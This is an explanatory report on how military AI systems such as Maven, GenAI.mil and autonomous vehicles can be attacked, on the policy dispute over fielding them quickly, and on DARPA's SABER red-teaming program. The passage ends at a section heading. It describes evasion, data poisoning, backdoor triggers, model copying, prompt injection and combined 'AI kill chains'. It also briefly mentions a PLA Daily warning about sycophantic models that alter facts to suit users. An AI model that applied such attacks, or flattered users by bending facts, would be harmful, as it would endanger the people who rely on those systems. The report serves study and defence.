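# Cyber-attack exposure of military AI systems and its effect on their use in combat

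## What military AI does and where it can be attacked

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as finding a vehicle in an aerial photograph, sorting intelligence reports or steering a truck across open ground. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for a task from many examples instead of having engineers write them. This method has made the software far more capable, but it has also given an enemy more to attack. Anyone who can influence the examples, or the scene in front of the sensor, may be able to change the output without breaking into a computer.

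The US Department of Defense had 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is any specific scenario in which the department employs AI, so the total indicates how widely AI has spread but not how much of it is used close to weapons. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritized speed and called for an "AI first" fighting force. Demand extends beyond the US. At the end of November, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for the software the US military uses to find targets.

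### Four kinds of system

Target recognition is the automatic detection and labelling of objects such as vehicles or launchers in images or other sensor data. The software typically draws a rectangle around each object and gives it a label and a score for how well it fits that label. Someone has to choose the minimum score for reporting an object. A lower minimum causes more false alarms but fewer missed objects. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman demonstrated target recognition with its new Lumberjack drone during an exercise called Operation Lethal Eagle. DefenseScoop reported that the drone detected targets autonomously through the Maven Smart System.

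Maven is the best-known decision-support system, a type of software that gathers and analyses information and gives a commander findings or options, but leaves the decision to a person. It began in April 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the original partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir developed the project into a full command platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The platform draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images put yellow boxes around possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and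 approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

The US military runs Maven in every combatant command (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, including reserves, under a licence (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official said that the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000, as the war with Iran drove up demand (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

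Self-steering vehicles and drones use AI to move. One example is the off-road ground vehicle that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose as the first machine to attack in SABER, its program for testing military AI against a simulated enemy. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes how such a vehicle drives. Perception software turns readings from cameras, lidar (a laser rangefinder), radar and satellite positioning into a map of the surroundings and classifies what is on it. Planning software works out which ground the vehicle can cross, and low-level controls then set direction and speed. An attacker who corrupts the perception software therefore also affects the steering, without tampering with the controls. Engineers add AI to small drones partly as a defence, so that a drone can finish its mission after enemy jamming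 has cut off the pilot. Removing the AI would prevent attacks on it but leave the drone vulnerable to jamming again.

Language-model assistants answer questions and draft documents. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that now include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

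*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to officials at a conference, some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal by September 2026, and about half a million used it nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official, which is hard to reconcile with the first. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and officials do not intend its models for combat. But the separation between commercial models and combat is weaker than this suggests, because the Pentagon also plans to put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top secret networks, and Maven was using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in March 2026.

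### How a model learns

A model is a long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. To train one for target recognition, people label the objects in a large collection of images, such as tanks and buses. The training program runs an image through the model, compares the answer with the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model labels most of the collection correctly. Engineers then freeze the numbers, save them to a file and install it on the system that will use it. Running the finished model on a new image is called inference.

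The model learns to recognize a launcher without anyone specifying what one looks like. Its criteria are spread across millions of numbers that no inspector can interpret, so testers have to judge the model by trying it out, and their results hold only for conditions like the ones they tested.

To fit a model on a vehicle's small onboard computer, engineers often store its numbers less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 32. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, identifies this conversion as an opening for attackers, since researchers have shown that it can trigger hidden behaviour in a model. Someone who tested the model only before the conversion could miss that behaviour.

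### One image, from drone to commander

Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher parked beside a wood. The enemy owns the launcher, so it can interfere with the scene without access to any computer. It can block the view with smoke or netting, or place a decoy launcher where the camera will see it. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters the scene or the input, perhaps with a painted pattern, so that a trained model misreads it. Bastian's list of points of attack begins with a slower method, in which the enemy stages scenes today so that the footage will corrupt the training of a later model.

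An enemy can also attack the drone's sensors. It can dazzle the camera, or feed the positioning receiver a false signal so that an accurate picture arrives with the wrong coordinates. If the drone recognises targets on board, an enemy that shoots it down may also recover the model stored on it.

The drone then sends the picture to the ground by radio. Jamming blocks the signal, and interception lets the enemy see what the drone is watching. An attacker who managed to insert data into the link could degrade the frames or replace them with old ones that don't show the launcher.

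On the ground, the image goes into a database that analysts and their software consult and that engineers may later use to train the model. An intruder could mislead the analysts by planting false information in the database, an attack called live-data corruption that leaves the model unchanged. Corrupting the training data is called data poisoning, and it changes how the model behaves from then on. An intruder who stole the data would learn what the force has been watching and for how long. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the owner pays, would lock everyone out of the database.

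The model processes the image and returns its box and label. An attacker with access to the model file can edit the model's numbers directly or install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark on a roof. An attacker without access to the file can still build a close copy of the model, or recover parts of its training data, by submitting enough inputs and recording the outputs. The attacker can then rehearse evasion attacks on the copy in private. Overloading the computer that runs the model delays the output, which can give a launcher time to drive away.

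The result appears on a map. Displays like Maven's use different colours for possible targets and friendly forces, so an intruder who could change the colour of an outline could mislead the operator without having to make the model misidentify anything. Where a language model summarises the reports that accompany the image, an enemy may try prompt injection, which means planting text in a report so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

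In the last step, an officer approves or rejects the target. An attacker can flood the officer's screen with false alarms or rely on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Tom's Hardware reported that the head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, one reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each recommendation, and twenty reviewers splitting the recommendations would have 72 seconds for each.

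Bastian's diagram of such a pipeline marks eight points of attack between the environment and the running model. It leaves out the screen and the officer but still covers much more than the usual account. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model", when anyone who wants to defeat or protect a fielded system has to consider everything around it.

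Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that, of 500 attacks in one dataset, 53.6 per cent targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2 per cent the data and only 11.2 per cent the deployed system. These figures are limited evidence against Bastian, because many attacks, as Krawczyk and colleagues caution, go unreported or come to light late, and a dataset tends to over-represent the kinds of attack people look for. Smith and Ingram's view is closer to Bastian's. They judge that an ordinary cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematically crafted input, provided the attacker already has access to the computers. Gaining that access is most of the difficulty on a closed military network.

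### What an attack takes away

Security specialists sort attacks by whether they damage a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Saltini (2024) gives military examples of each in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, an essay for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. An attack on integrity makes data or output wrong, as when doctored drone imagery hides a mobile launcher or poisoned training data makes a model register friendly troops as hostile. An attack on confidentiality reveals something secret, such as classified material that an outsider infers from a model trained on it. An attack on availability stops or slows a system when its users need it. For example, an attacker could knock out the software that manages logistics, so that supplies run short at a critical moment.

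Saltini points out that availability attacks such as ransomware are not unique to AI. Smith and Ingram describe a version more specific to AI, in which the attacker floods the system with false positives. The software keeps running, but its users can no longer rely on it.

AI changes confidentiality more, because a system can combine files to reveal sensitive information even when each file is protected. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system with authorized access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. When someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system combines the files into an assessment of weak points that no single document contained.

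GenAI.mil's Gemini tool checks answers against stored Google search results to reduce invented facts. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members feared this default could corrupt the data. Their concern is reasonable in principle, since anyone can publish on the web, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited this route.

### Three sources of trouble

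Discussions of "vulnerable" military AI tend to conflate problems with different causes. Saltini, for example, treats poisoning and evasion as forms of cyber attack and moves between them and the technology's general unreliability. Distinguishing intrusion, manipulation and unprovoked failure is useful because they call for different remedies.

Intrusion is unauthorised access to the computers, networks or software on which a system runs. The familiar defences are access controls, software updates and monitoring. Smith and Ingram see attackers of AI systems moving from the traditional goals of gaining privileges and spreading through a network towards altering a system's output. A slight loss of accuracy in a target detector may serve an enemy better than a crash, because its operators are less likely to notice.

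Manipulation targets what a model learns or perceives, and it may involve no intrusion. Armies have always used decoys and camouflage, but machine-learning models can also be deceived by changes that a human observer cannot see. In one experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a faint layer of noise made a model label a school bus an ostrich. Poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, is newer still, since a conventional program does not take its rules from data. Ordinary security tools offer limited help against poisoning, because a poisoned photograph is a valid image file that contains no malicious code.

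Military AI can also fail without an attacker. Besides having ordinary software bugs, a trained model can run exactly as its engineers built it and still be wrong because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it meets in use. Snow may be enough to cause an error, as may a type of truck missing from the training images. Researchers have studied this problem a good deal. The evidence on deliberate attacks is more limited. According to DARPA's *SABER* program page, they have been demonstrated in laboratories since 2014, mostly under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, but there has been no practical demonstration in an operational setting.

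The categories overlap in practice. An intruder may break in to poison the data, and a commander who sees a wrong label often cannot tell whether weather or sabotage caused it. Sandia's testers therefore assess all three: resistance to attacks on the AI, the cyber security of the AI component, and performance in conditions that differ from those in which the AI was developed.

### The dispute

People openly disagree about what all this implies for combat. Saltini wants armed forces to adopt AI only with the greatest caution and to keep it out of critical nuclear command functions altogether. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly endangers the United States more than "imperfect alignment" does, alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,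 report shows* (2026) includes his remark and a result from GAO's survey of officials on ten AI projects. Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. That could mean that the systems were unready or that the engineers were conscientious, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Bastian, by contrast, assumed that nobody yet knew how large the operational risk was. So the disagreement is about what an army should do, as well as whether the weaknesses exist. The army could keep AI out of combat until it can defend the systems, field them now and fix faults as they appear, or first find out how often a capable enemy's attacks would succeed.

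## Hold AI back from combat, or field it quickly

### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Saltini argued in March 2024 that armed forces should be cautious with AI, but she did not ask them to give it up. She reasons that building a military AI system takes data, computing power and skilled engineers, while attacking one often takes less money and expertise because attackers can rely on weaknesses that are widespread in the technology. Every system that a rich country fields may therefore give poorer opponents an opening. One of her examples is North Korea, which has struggled to develop military AI under sanctions but has already used AI to support its hacking. She thinks groups with no state behind them could disrupt military operations too.

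Making an AI system more resilient to attack often reduces its performance, and fixing one weakness can aggravate another. For example, engineers might train a target detector to ignore faint patterns that an enemy could add to an image. If some of those patterns also helped the detector to distinguish a launcher from a truck, the hardened version will miss more launchers when nobody is attacking it. The commander has to choose between a detector that performs better on most days and one that is harder to deceive.

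Saltini concludes that armed forces should decide where to use AI by measuring the risk, and should develop metrics for how a cyber weakness would affect each area of use. By that standard, a model that predicts when trucks need repair could go into service with weaknesses that would rule out a model that picks targets. She also recommends that people oversee the systems and return to manual control if something looks wrong, and that governments pay for research into better defences. She rejects AI outright only for critical functions in nuclear command. Soldiers can take over a job from software only if they still know how to do it, so an army would have to keep training people for work that it had otherwise automated.

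The difference in cost is less decisive than it appears, because Saltini compares the cost of an attack with that of designing and training the system. An army needs to know whether the attack costs more than the defence that would stop it. That depends heavily on the access the attack requires. Anyone can paint a pattern on a truck, whereas an attacker who wants to alter a classified training set has to get into the network that holds it. Saltini also cites no case in which an enemy corrupted a military AI system in use. She writes that adversaries are probably working on such attacks already. This is an inference, though a reasonable one given how much Russia and China invest in cyber operations.

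### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

Chinese defence specialists have expressed some of the same worries about their own armed forces. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick searched a Chinese journal database for pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence", discarded the irrelevant results and read the rest in full. Of the 130, 59 discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology. Authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

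The articles discuss many of the same cyber security problems as Saltini. One group of PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 cyber attack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced armed forces are vulnerable to intrusion. They wrote that it is hard to prevent network paralysis, in which an attack disables the computers and links a force depends on, and to stop intruders from tampering with algorithms or destroying data. Other authors warned that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system made errors or became unusable. This problem can grow as an AI programme expands, because the force has more data to protect.

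The experts thought uncertainty made these risks worse. A force that cannot tell whether an enemy is already inside its networks has reason to doubt its AI even when nothing is wrong. The same uncertainty is a problem for Saltini's proposal, because people can return to manual control in response to an anomaly only if they notice it, and a careful intruder would try not to cause one.

Some of the doubts were about data and testing rather than hacking. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training models, and data from exercises may not resemble a real battle. Even combat data could be hard to label correctly if the enemy had used deception. Several authors also saw limits to testing, because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

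The articles support Saltini's premises better than her conclusion. They generally favored China developing military AI, which they described as an opportunity to overtake the United States, and most described the US as ahead. For cyber security they mainly proposed technical remedies, such as networks that keep working after damage and "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device even inside the network. Bresnick found at least one expert who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI.

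Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence these authors or their views have within the PLA. Many of them probably had no access to secret programmes, and those who did would be unlikely to discuss them in public. Censorship may also have removed the bluntest criticism. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of present weaknesses. A call for better network defences, for example, counted as a worry about existing ones. This is a sensible way to read guarded writing, but it could overstate the problem, since engineers often recommend more work on their own subject. The search terms may also have skewed the sample, because besides "weapon", Bresnick paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which are likely to find authors who already write about danger.

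### Newer Chinese writing

Chinese writers have continued to express these doubts since 2022, but mostly alongside calls to adopt AI. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper, and found that the PLA acknowledged the risks of malfunction, biased data and enemy manipulation but remained committed to AI.

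In August 2025, researchers from the Joint Staff of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces, wrote of a "trust crisis" because people cannot see how AI reaches its decisions. They also expected AI to make cyber security more uncertain, as each side used it to look for gaps in its own defences and the enemy's. Colville, who summarises their article in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, cautions that the PLA may have made it public to send a signal or to mislead.

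The war with Iran also strengthened the argument in China for fielding AI quickly. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged faster integration, Liu (2026) reported. In May the newspaper complained that some units distrusted new equipment or stored it like treasure instead of using it. The complaint named no units and did not indicate how common the problem was, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. In June *PLA Daily* warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026).

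*PLA Daily* also regularly assures readers that human commanders will keep the final say. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* presents counts from a keyword search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the rate of such assertions rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 articles on AI. These counts reflect what editors choose to repeat, which may differ from what units do.

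PLA writers see the same weaknesses in an enemy's AI as an opportunity. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a concept of "counter-AI warfare" that calls for attacking data, algorithms and computing power simultaneously. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, a force used decoy guns and false troop signatures to draw fire from opponents who had AI-assisted targeting. The opponents gave away their positions by firing and lost more than half of their fire units. The exercise is some evidence that a capable enemy is preparing to deceive military AI, although the decoys could have fooled human observers too.

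### The case for speed

American advocates of speed worry about what China will do while the US waits. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made its version of this argument in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future, in which the ability to learn and update quickly is decisive. He argues that commercial models are improving so fast that a force using models "months or years old" would fall behind. He therefore asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

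He gives no estimate of either risk and does not define "imperfect alignment", so the phrase may or may not cover a model that works as intended until an enemy deceives it. The unclassified text contains no requirement to test models against attack, though it refers to classified annexes that may deal with security.

Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and his orders require buyers to make this a primary criterion when choosing future models. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office have seven days to justify the refusal. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects to follow the example of seven "pace-setting projects". One of the seven, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents, programs that perform tasks with little supervision,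 for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

The most disputed passage concerns security approval and testing. Hegseth tells the department to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. He seems to count testing and approval among the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, the words could instead mean removing whatever prevents a team from getting its system tested and approved. He also tells officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

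To carry this out, the under secretary for research and engineering was to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board may waive "non-statutory" requirements, which are the department's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. It can refer other obstacles to senior officials for a quick decision. The memorandum does not list the testing and security rules that the board may waive or specify what should replace them.

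In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to approval and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This view has a serious basis, because troops can die when a useful tool arrives late as well as when a tool fails. Reviewers who count only deaths from failed tools will tend to recommend delay.

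The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) explains more fully why China makes delay dangerous. The institute argues that the US is good at inventing things but poor at spreading them through its forces. China can take a commercial technique, buy it through military contracts and extend it across the PLA, with the state directing universities, laboratories and companies towards the same goal. The US cannot copy that political system, so it has to reduce the delay between a successful trial and general use. The institute's main example is security approval. A program that one service has approved may have to go through the process again before another can use it. Hegseth's memorandum calls for "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's approval.

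Reciprocity is the easiest part of the plan to defend on security grounds, since it removes repeated work without necessarily removing the first review. But if the first reviewers miss a weakness, everyone who relies on their approval inherits it.

### What use can reveal

Advocates of speed also argue that it improves safety, because using a system reveals faults that a review would miss. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather their feedback "within days not years", and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is plausible because soldiers may meet conditions that testers did not imagine, and can report what went wrong. Some of the writers Bresnick cites complained that no test could cover every situation, but that is also a reason not to wait for a complete test.

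*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), by two former Pentagon officials, describes a programme to modernise the military's operations centres in which the tools' future users worked directly with technology experts. The programme produced a basic working version in 18 months and went into use around the world six months later. The example is better evidence about speed than about faults, because Plumb once headed the office that led the programme and the article gives no error rates or results from simulated attacks.

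Frequent updates might also hinder an enemy, since an attacker who had spent months rehearsing against a copy of a model could find that the real one had changed. But the benefit would be small if the same attack worked on the new version, and every update gives someone another chance to insert a backdoor.

Learning from use works best for faults that people can see. If a detector labels every snow-covered shed as a launcher, its users will complain within days. They are much less likely to notice a launcher it failed to report, or a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared. An enemy with a good attack has reason to save it for a war, and by then operators may have stopped checking the system after months of reliable service. Checking whether the model was right can also be difficult when the evidence is in enemy territory or a strike has destroyed it. Field experience could therefore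 correct many visible faults without making the system any less vulnerable to sabotage.

### How each side answers the other

Hegseth's critics mostly object to the choice between speed and oversight that the memorandum appears to offer. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law paper from George Washington University, criticises the memorandum for assuming that more of one means less of the other. The department had previously treated oversight as a baseline for every system, but the paper argues that the memorandum makes it a "negotiable exception".

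The paper objects partly because of staffing. Officials need time and expertise to decide whether a team can safely skip a test, and more waivers mean more such decisions. Yet retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the department's purchasing workforce. The paper also criticises a new contract clause that allows the military "any lawful use" of the AI it buys, because the clause leaves the government to manage risks that a vendor's restrictions might otherwise have limited. On this argument, weakening oversight does not reliably speed up fielding, since the department may lack the people to use its new freedom well.

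Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at the same university, told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, that the memorandum does not mention "compensating controls", meaning safeguards to replace the rules that the board waives. If the board let a team skip a long trial before deployment, for example, it could require the team to monitor the system closely afterwards and be ready to withdraw it. Tillipman expects contractors to face heavy pressure to shorten their timelines and asks which testing and certification baselines will remain.

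Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes further, objecting that the department does not measure success by reliability or performance. Hegseth ordered measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and he wants those measures to guide funding. The objection is partly fair, because heavy use is poor evidence that a system is accurate. But the measure of mission impact would capture some of what Inkstick thinks is missing if the department defines it well.

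Some critics accept most of Hegseth's diagnosis. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes the removal of internal barriers as overdue but insufficient. A single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months, which is too slow for models that change every few weeks or months. Yet the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem", because the department also lacks engineers, computers, usable data and independent testers, especially after Hegseth cut its operational test office. The department missed its July 2026 deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations. War on the Rocks also argues that hasty testing can slow adoption, since soldiers avoid tools when nobody has documented how they fail. *PLA Daily* has complained that some units distrusted new equipment, which suggests that mistrust is a problem in China too.

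Plumb and Horowitz, who defend faster adoption, call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy". They argue that people who would delay military AI out of concern overlook the human oversight and accountability that the Pentagon already requires. Their argument depends on those safeguards remaining in place, but they made it in August 2025, five months before Hegseth created a board with the power to waive internal rules.

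The Foreign Policy Research Institute concedes more, warning that forcing offices to share data gives attackers more targets and increases the risk of espionage, especially if security work does not keep pace. Under its remedy, "safe speed", every team granted a waiver would have to keep evaluating the system, record where the system's data and software came from, and maintain an audit trail. The institute also wants the department to measure how quickly a team can undo a bad update. These conditions bring its position close to that of the law paper.

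American policy moved some way in this direction in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but it also makes assurance one of its four principles. Agencies must test AI systems and ensure they are reliable, robust and controllable. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that neither a company nor an enemy can disable a system that troops depend on, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Keeping out an enemy requires technical defences, because a contract can bind only the company.

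The president gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods and a strategy that sets baseline security practices for AI. The order also provides for an AI test range, if money is available, and for joint red-team exercises with companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless interprets the order as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed, because it replaced a more cautious Biden-era policy. War on the Rocks objects that the order directs no funding to assurance and puts no office in charge of it. Both criticisms are consistent with the order's text. The White House has accepted that fast adoption needs testing and security, but it has not yet shown that the department can provide them at the required pace.

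The push for speed has not settled the problem of repeated approvals either. On 27 October, nine months after Hegseth called for rapid reciprocity, Under Secretary Emil Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. The study will examine whether a common or reciprocal system of security authorization is feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

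### The questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how many mistakes an army should tolerate in order to gain an advantage. Much of the rest turns on facts that neither Saltini nor Hegseth establishes:

1. How often can an enemy get the access that an attack requires? Saltini's argument is strongest if cheap attacks can reach important systems. It is weaker if the cheap attacks only affect what a camera sees and the worst ones require a long, expensive intrusion into a closed network.

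2. Do attacks that work in a laboratory also work in the field? A painted pattern has to survive distance, weather and changes of angle, and poisoned data has to get through the selection and cleaning that come before training. If an attack must also be rebuilt after each update, Hegseth's rapid releases are themselves a partial defence.

3. How much performance does protection cost? A large loss would force commanders into the choice that Saltini describes. If the loss is small, there is little reason to field an unprotected system, whichever side is right about speed.

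4. Do people notice when AI is wrong, and can they take over? Manual control and learning from use both depend on this. If operators usually miss errors, Saltini's safeguard will often fail, and so will Hegseth's plan to correct systems through feedback.

5. How much delay do security reviews and testing actually cause? The Barrier Removal Board can save a lot of time if unnecessary internal rules are the main obstacle. It can save much less if teams are waiting for engineers, computers, data or money.

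6. What does a delay cost in combat? The answer depends partly on how quickly China is putting AI to effective use, which is hard to judge from a press that both urges the PLA on and complains about unused equipment. It also depends on whether the AI improves on what people already do. In evaluations by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Those figures predate the war with Iran, and no newer public test shows whether Maven has caught up. A less accurate system may still be worth having if it searches far more images and analysts have time to check its findings.

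## The case for measuring the risk first

Only measurement can settle several of these questions. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who runs SABER for DARPA, thought the military had done very little of it. In March 2025, when no one had yet demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, he told prospective contractors that armed forces were already using AI-enabled drones and gun turrets without knowing the risks.

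Someone who takes this view can accept every laboratory result that worries Saltini and still doubt that an enemy could repeat it in combat. But the view also undercuts Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than going ahead, because nobody has measured the risks of going ahead. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that before the Army deploys unmanned ground vehicles at full scale, it has to make sure they can be trusted, partly by having a red team test them thoroughly under operational conditions.

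### What laboratory attacks leave out

In most published experiments, the researchers controlled the exact image that reached the model and had a copy of its parameters, from which they could calculate the change most likely to cause an error. An enemy would usually start with neither advantage, according to Bastian's call for proposals. The enemy would have to steal or reconstruct the model, then make the altered input work in changing field conditions.

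Bastian therefore treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound on what attacks would achieve in practice. The bound is rough because laboratory studies usually try one technique at a time, and a combination might do more damage than any single attack in the literature. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine techniques to cause harm.

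The call for proposals also says that, while the risk is unmeasured, the laboratory findings may make the department less willing to adopt AI. If the risk is lower than those findings suggest, good measurements could help the department field AI sooner.

The department has a six-step procedure for testing ordinary cyber security. It starts with working out the requirements and ends with a simulated attack by a team playing the enemy. According to Bastian's slides, only the first three steps had AI counterparts, which were theoretical or piecemeal. The department also had no testing ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

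### How SABER works

SABER is a 24-month program to build one such red team and develop a method that others can copy. Its hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques of four kinds will assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. Physical techniques change the scene, for example with a decoy or a printed pattern. Adversarial-AI techniques calculate which change will mislead a model. Cyber techniques break into the computers, and electronic warfare uses light, radio or other emissions to interfere with the sensors.

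The program centers on combining them. A team might break into a computer to copy a vehicle's model, use the copy to design a misleading pattern, and print the pattern on a material that does not glare in sunlight. Bastian calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain" and states in his slides that no earlier work had combined all four kinds.

An attack counts only if it works through the AI. The red team may corrupt the camera feed so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the measurement focused on the AI, but it also means a commander can't learn from SABER whether the AI is the easiest part of the vehicle to attack. An enemy who had already broken in could attack another part instead.

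The program starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, nine months of attacks on small rotary-wing drones, and about two months for writing up the methods. Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and each experiment lasts at least a week. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing techniques, to set a baseline.

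The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed on the way to a destination, and the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that the drones complete by themselves. The vehicle follows fairly predictable paths and has many kinds of sensor, while the drones move freely in three dimensions and probably have only optical and thermal sensors. A method that works on two such different systems has a better chance of working on others.

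One bidder assumed, in a question to DARPA, that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's off-road driving program, and DARPA did not correct this in its reply. According to Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, RACER's software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, and several companies have grown out of the program. A weakness in that software could therefore be present in many vehicles.

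### What the red team knows

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team starts with general information about the target and its supporting computers, but without passwords, ready-made backdoors or a copy of the model. DARPA also plans to compare four levels of access. White-box access lets an attacker see everything inside the model, and grey-box access only part of it. Black-box access lets an attacker submit inputs and observe outputs, while hidden-box access normally does not allow even that.

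This comparison may be the most valuable part of the program, because much of the argument between Saltini and Hegseth depends on how much access an attack requires. If an attack works only with white-box access, guarding the model file is a good defence. An attack that works with hidden-box access would be much more worrying, since an enemy could try it on a vehicle it had only watched from a distance.

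Other conditions are also fairly realistic. The red team may corrupt training data, but DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's engineers will train on the corrupted data. The experiments will vary how easy the attacks are to notice and account for decisions by a person supervising the machine.

SABER covers only models that interpret sensor data, so it will not measure the risk from the language models on GenAI.mil or in Maven. It also excludes work on defences. The red team will share its findings with the engineers whose systems it attacks, but nobody in the program is assigned to fix those systems.

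### How DARPA will score the attacks

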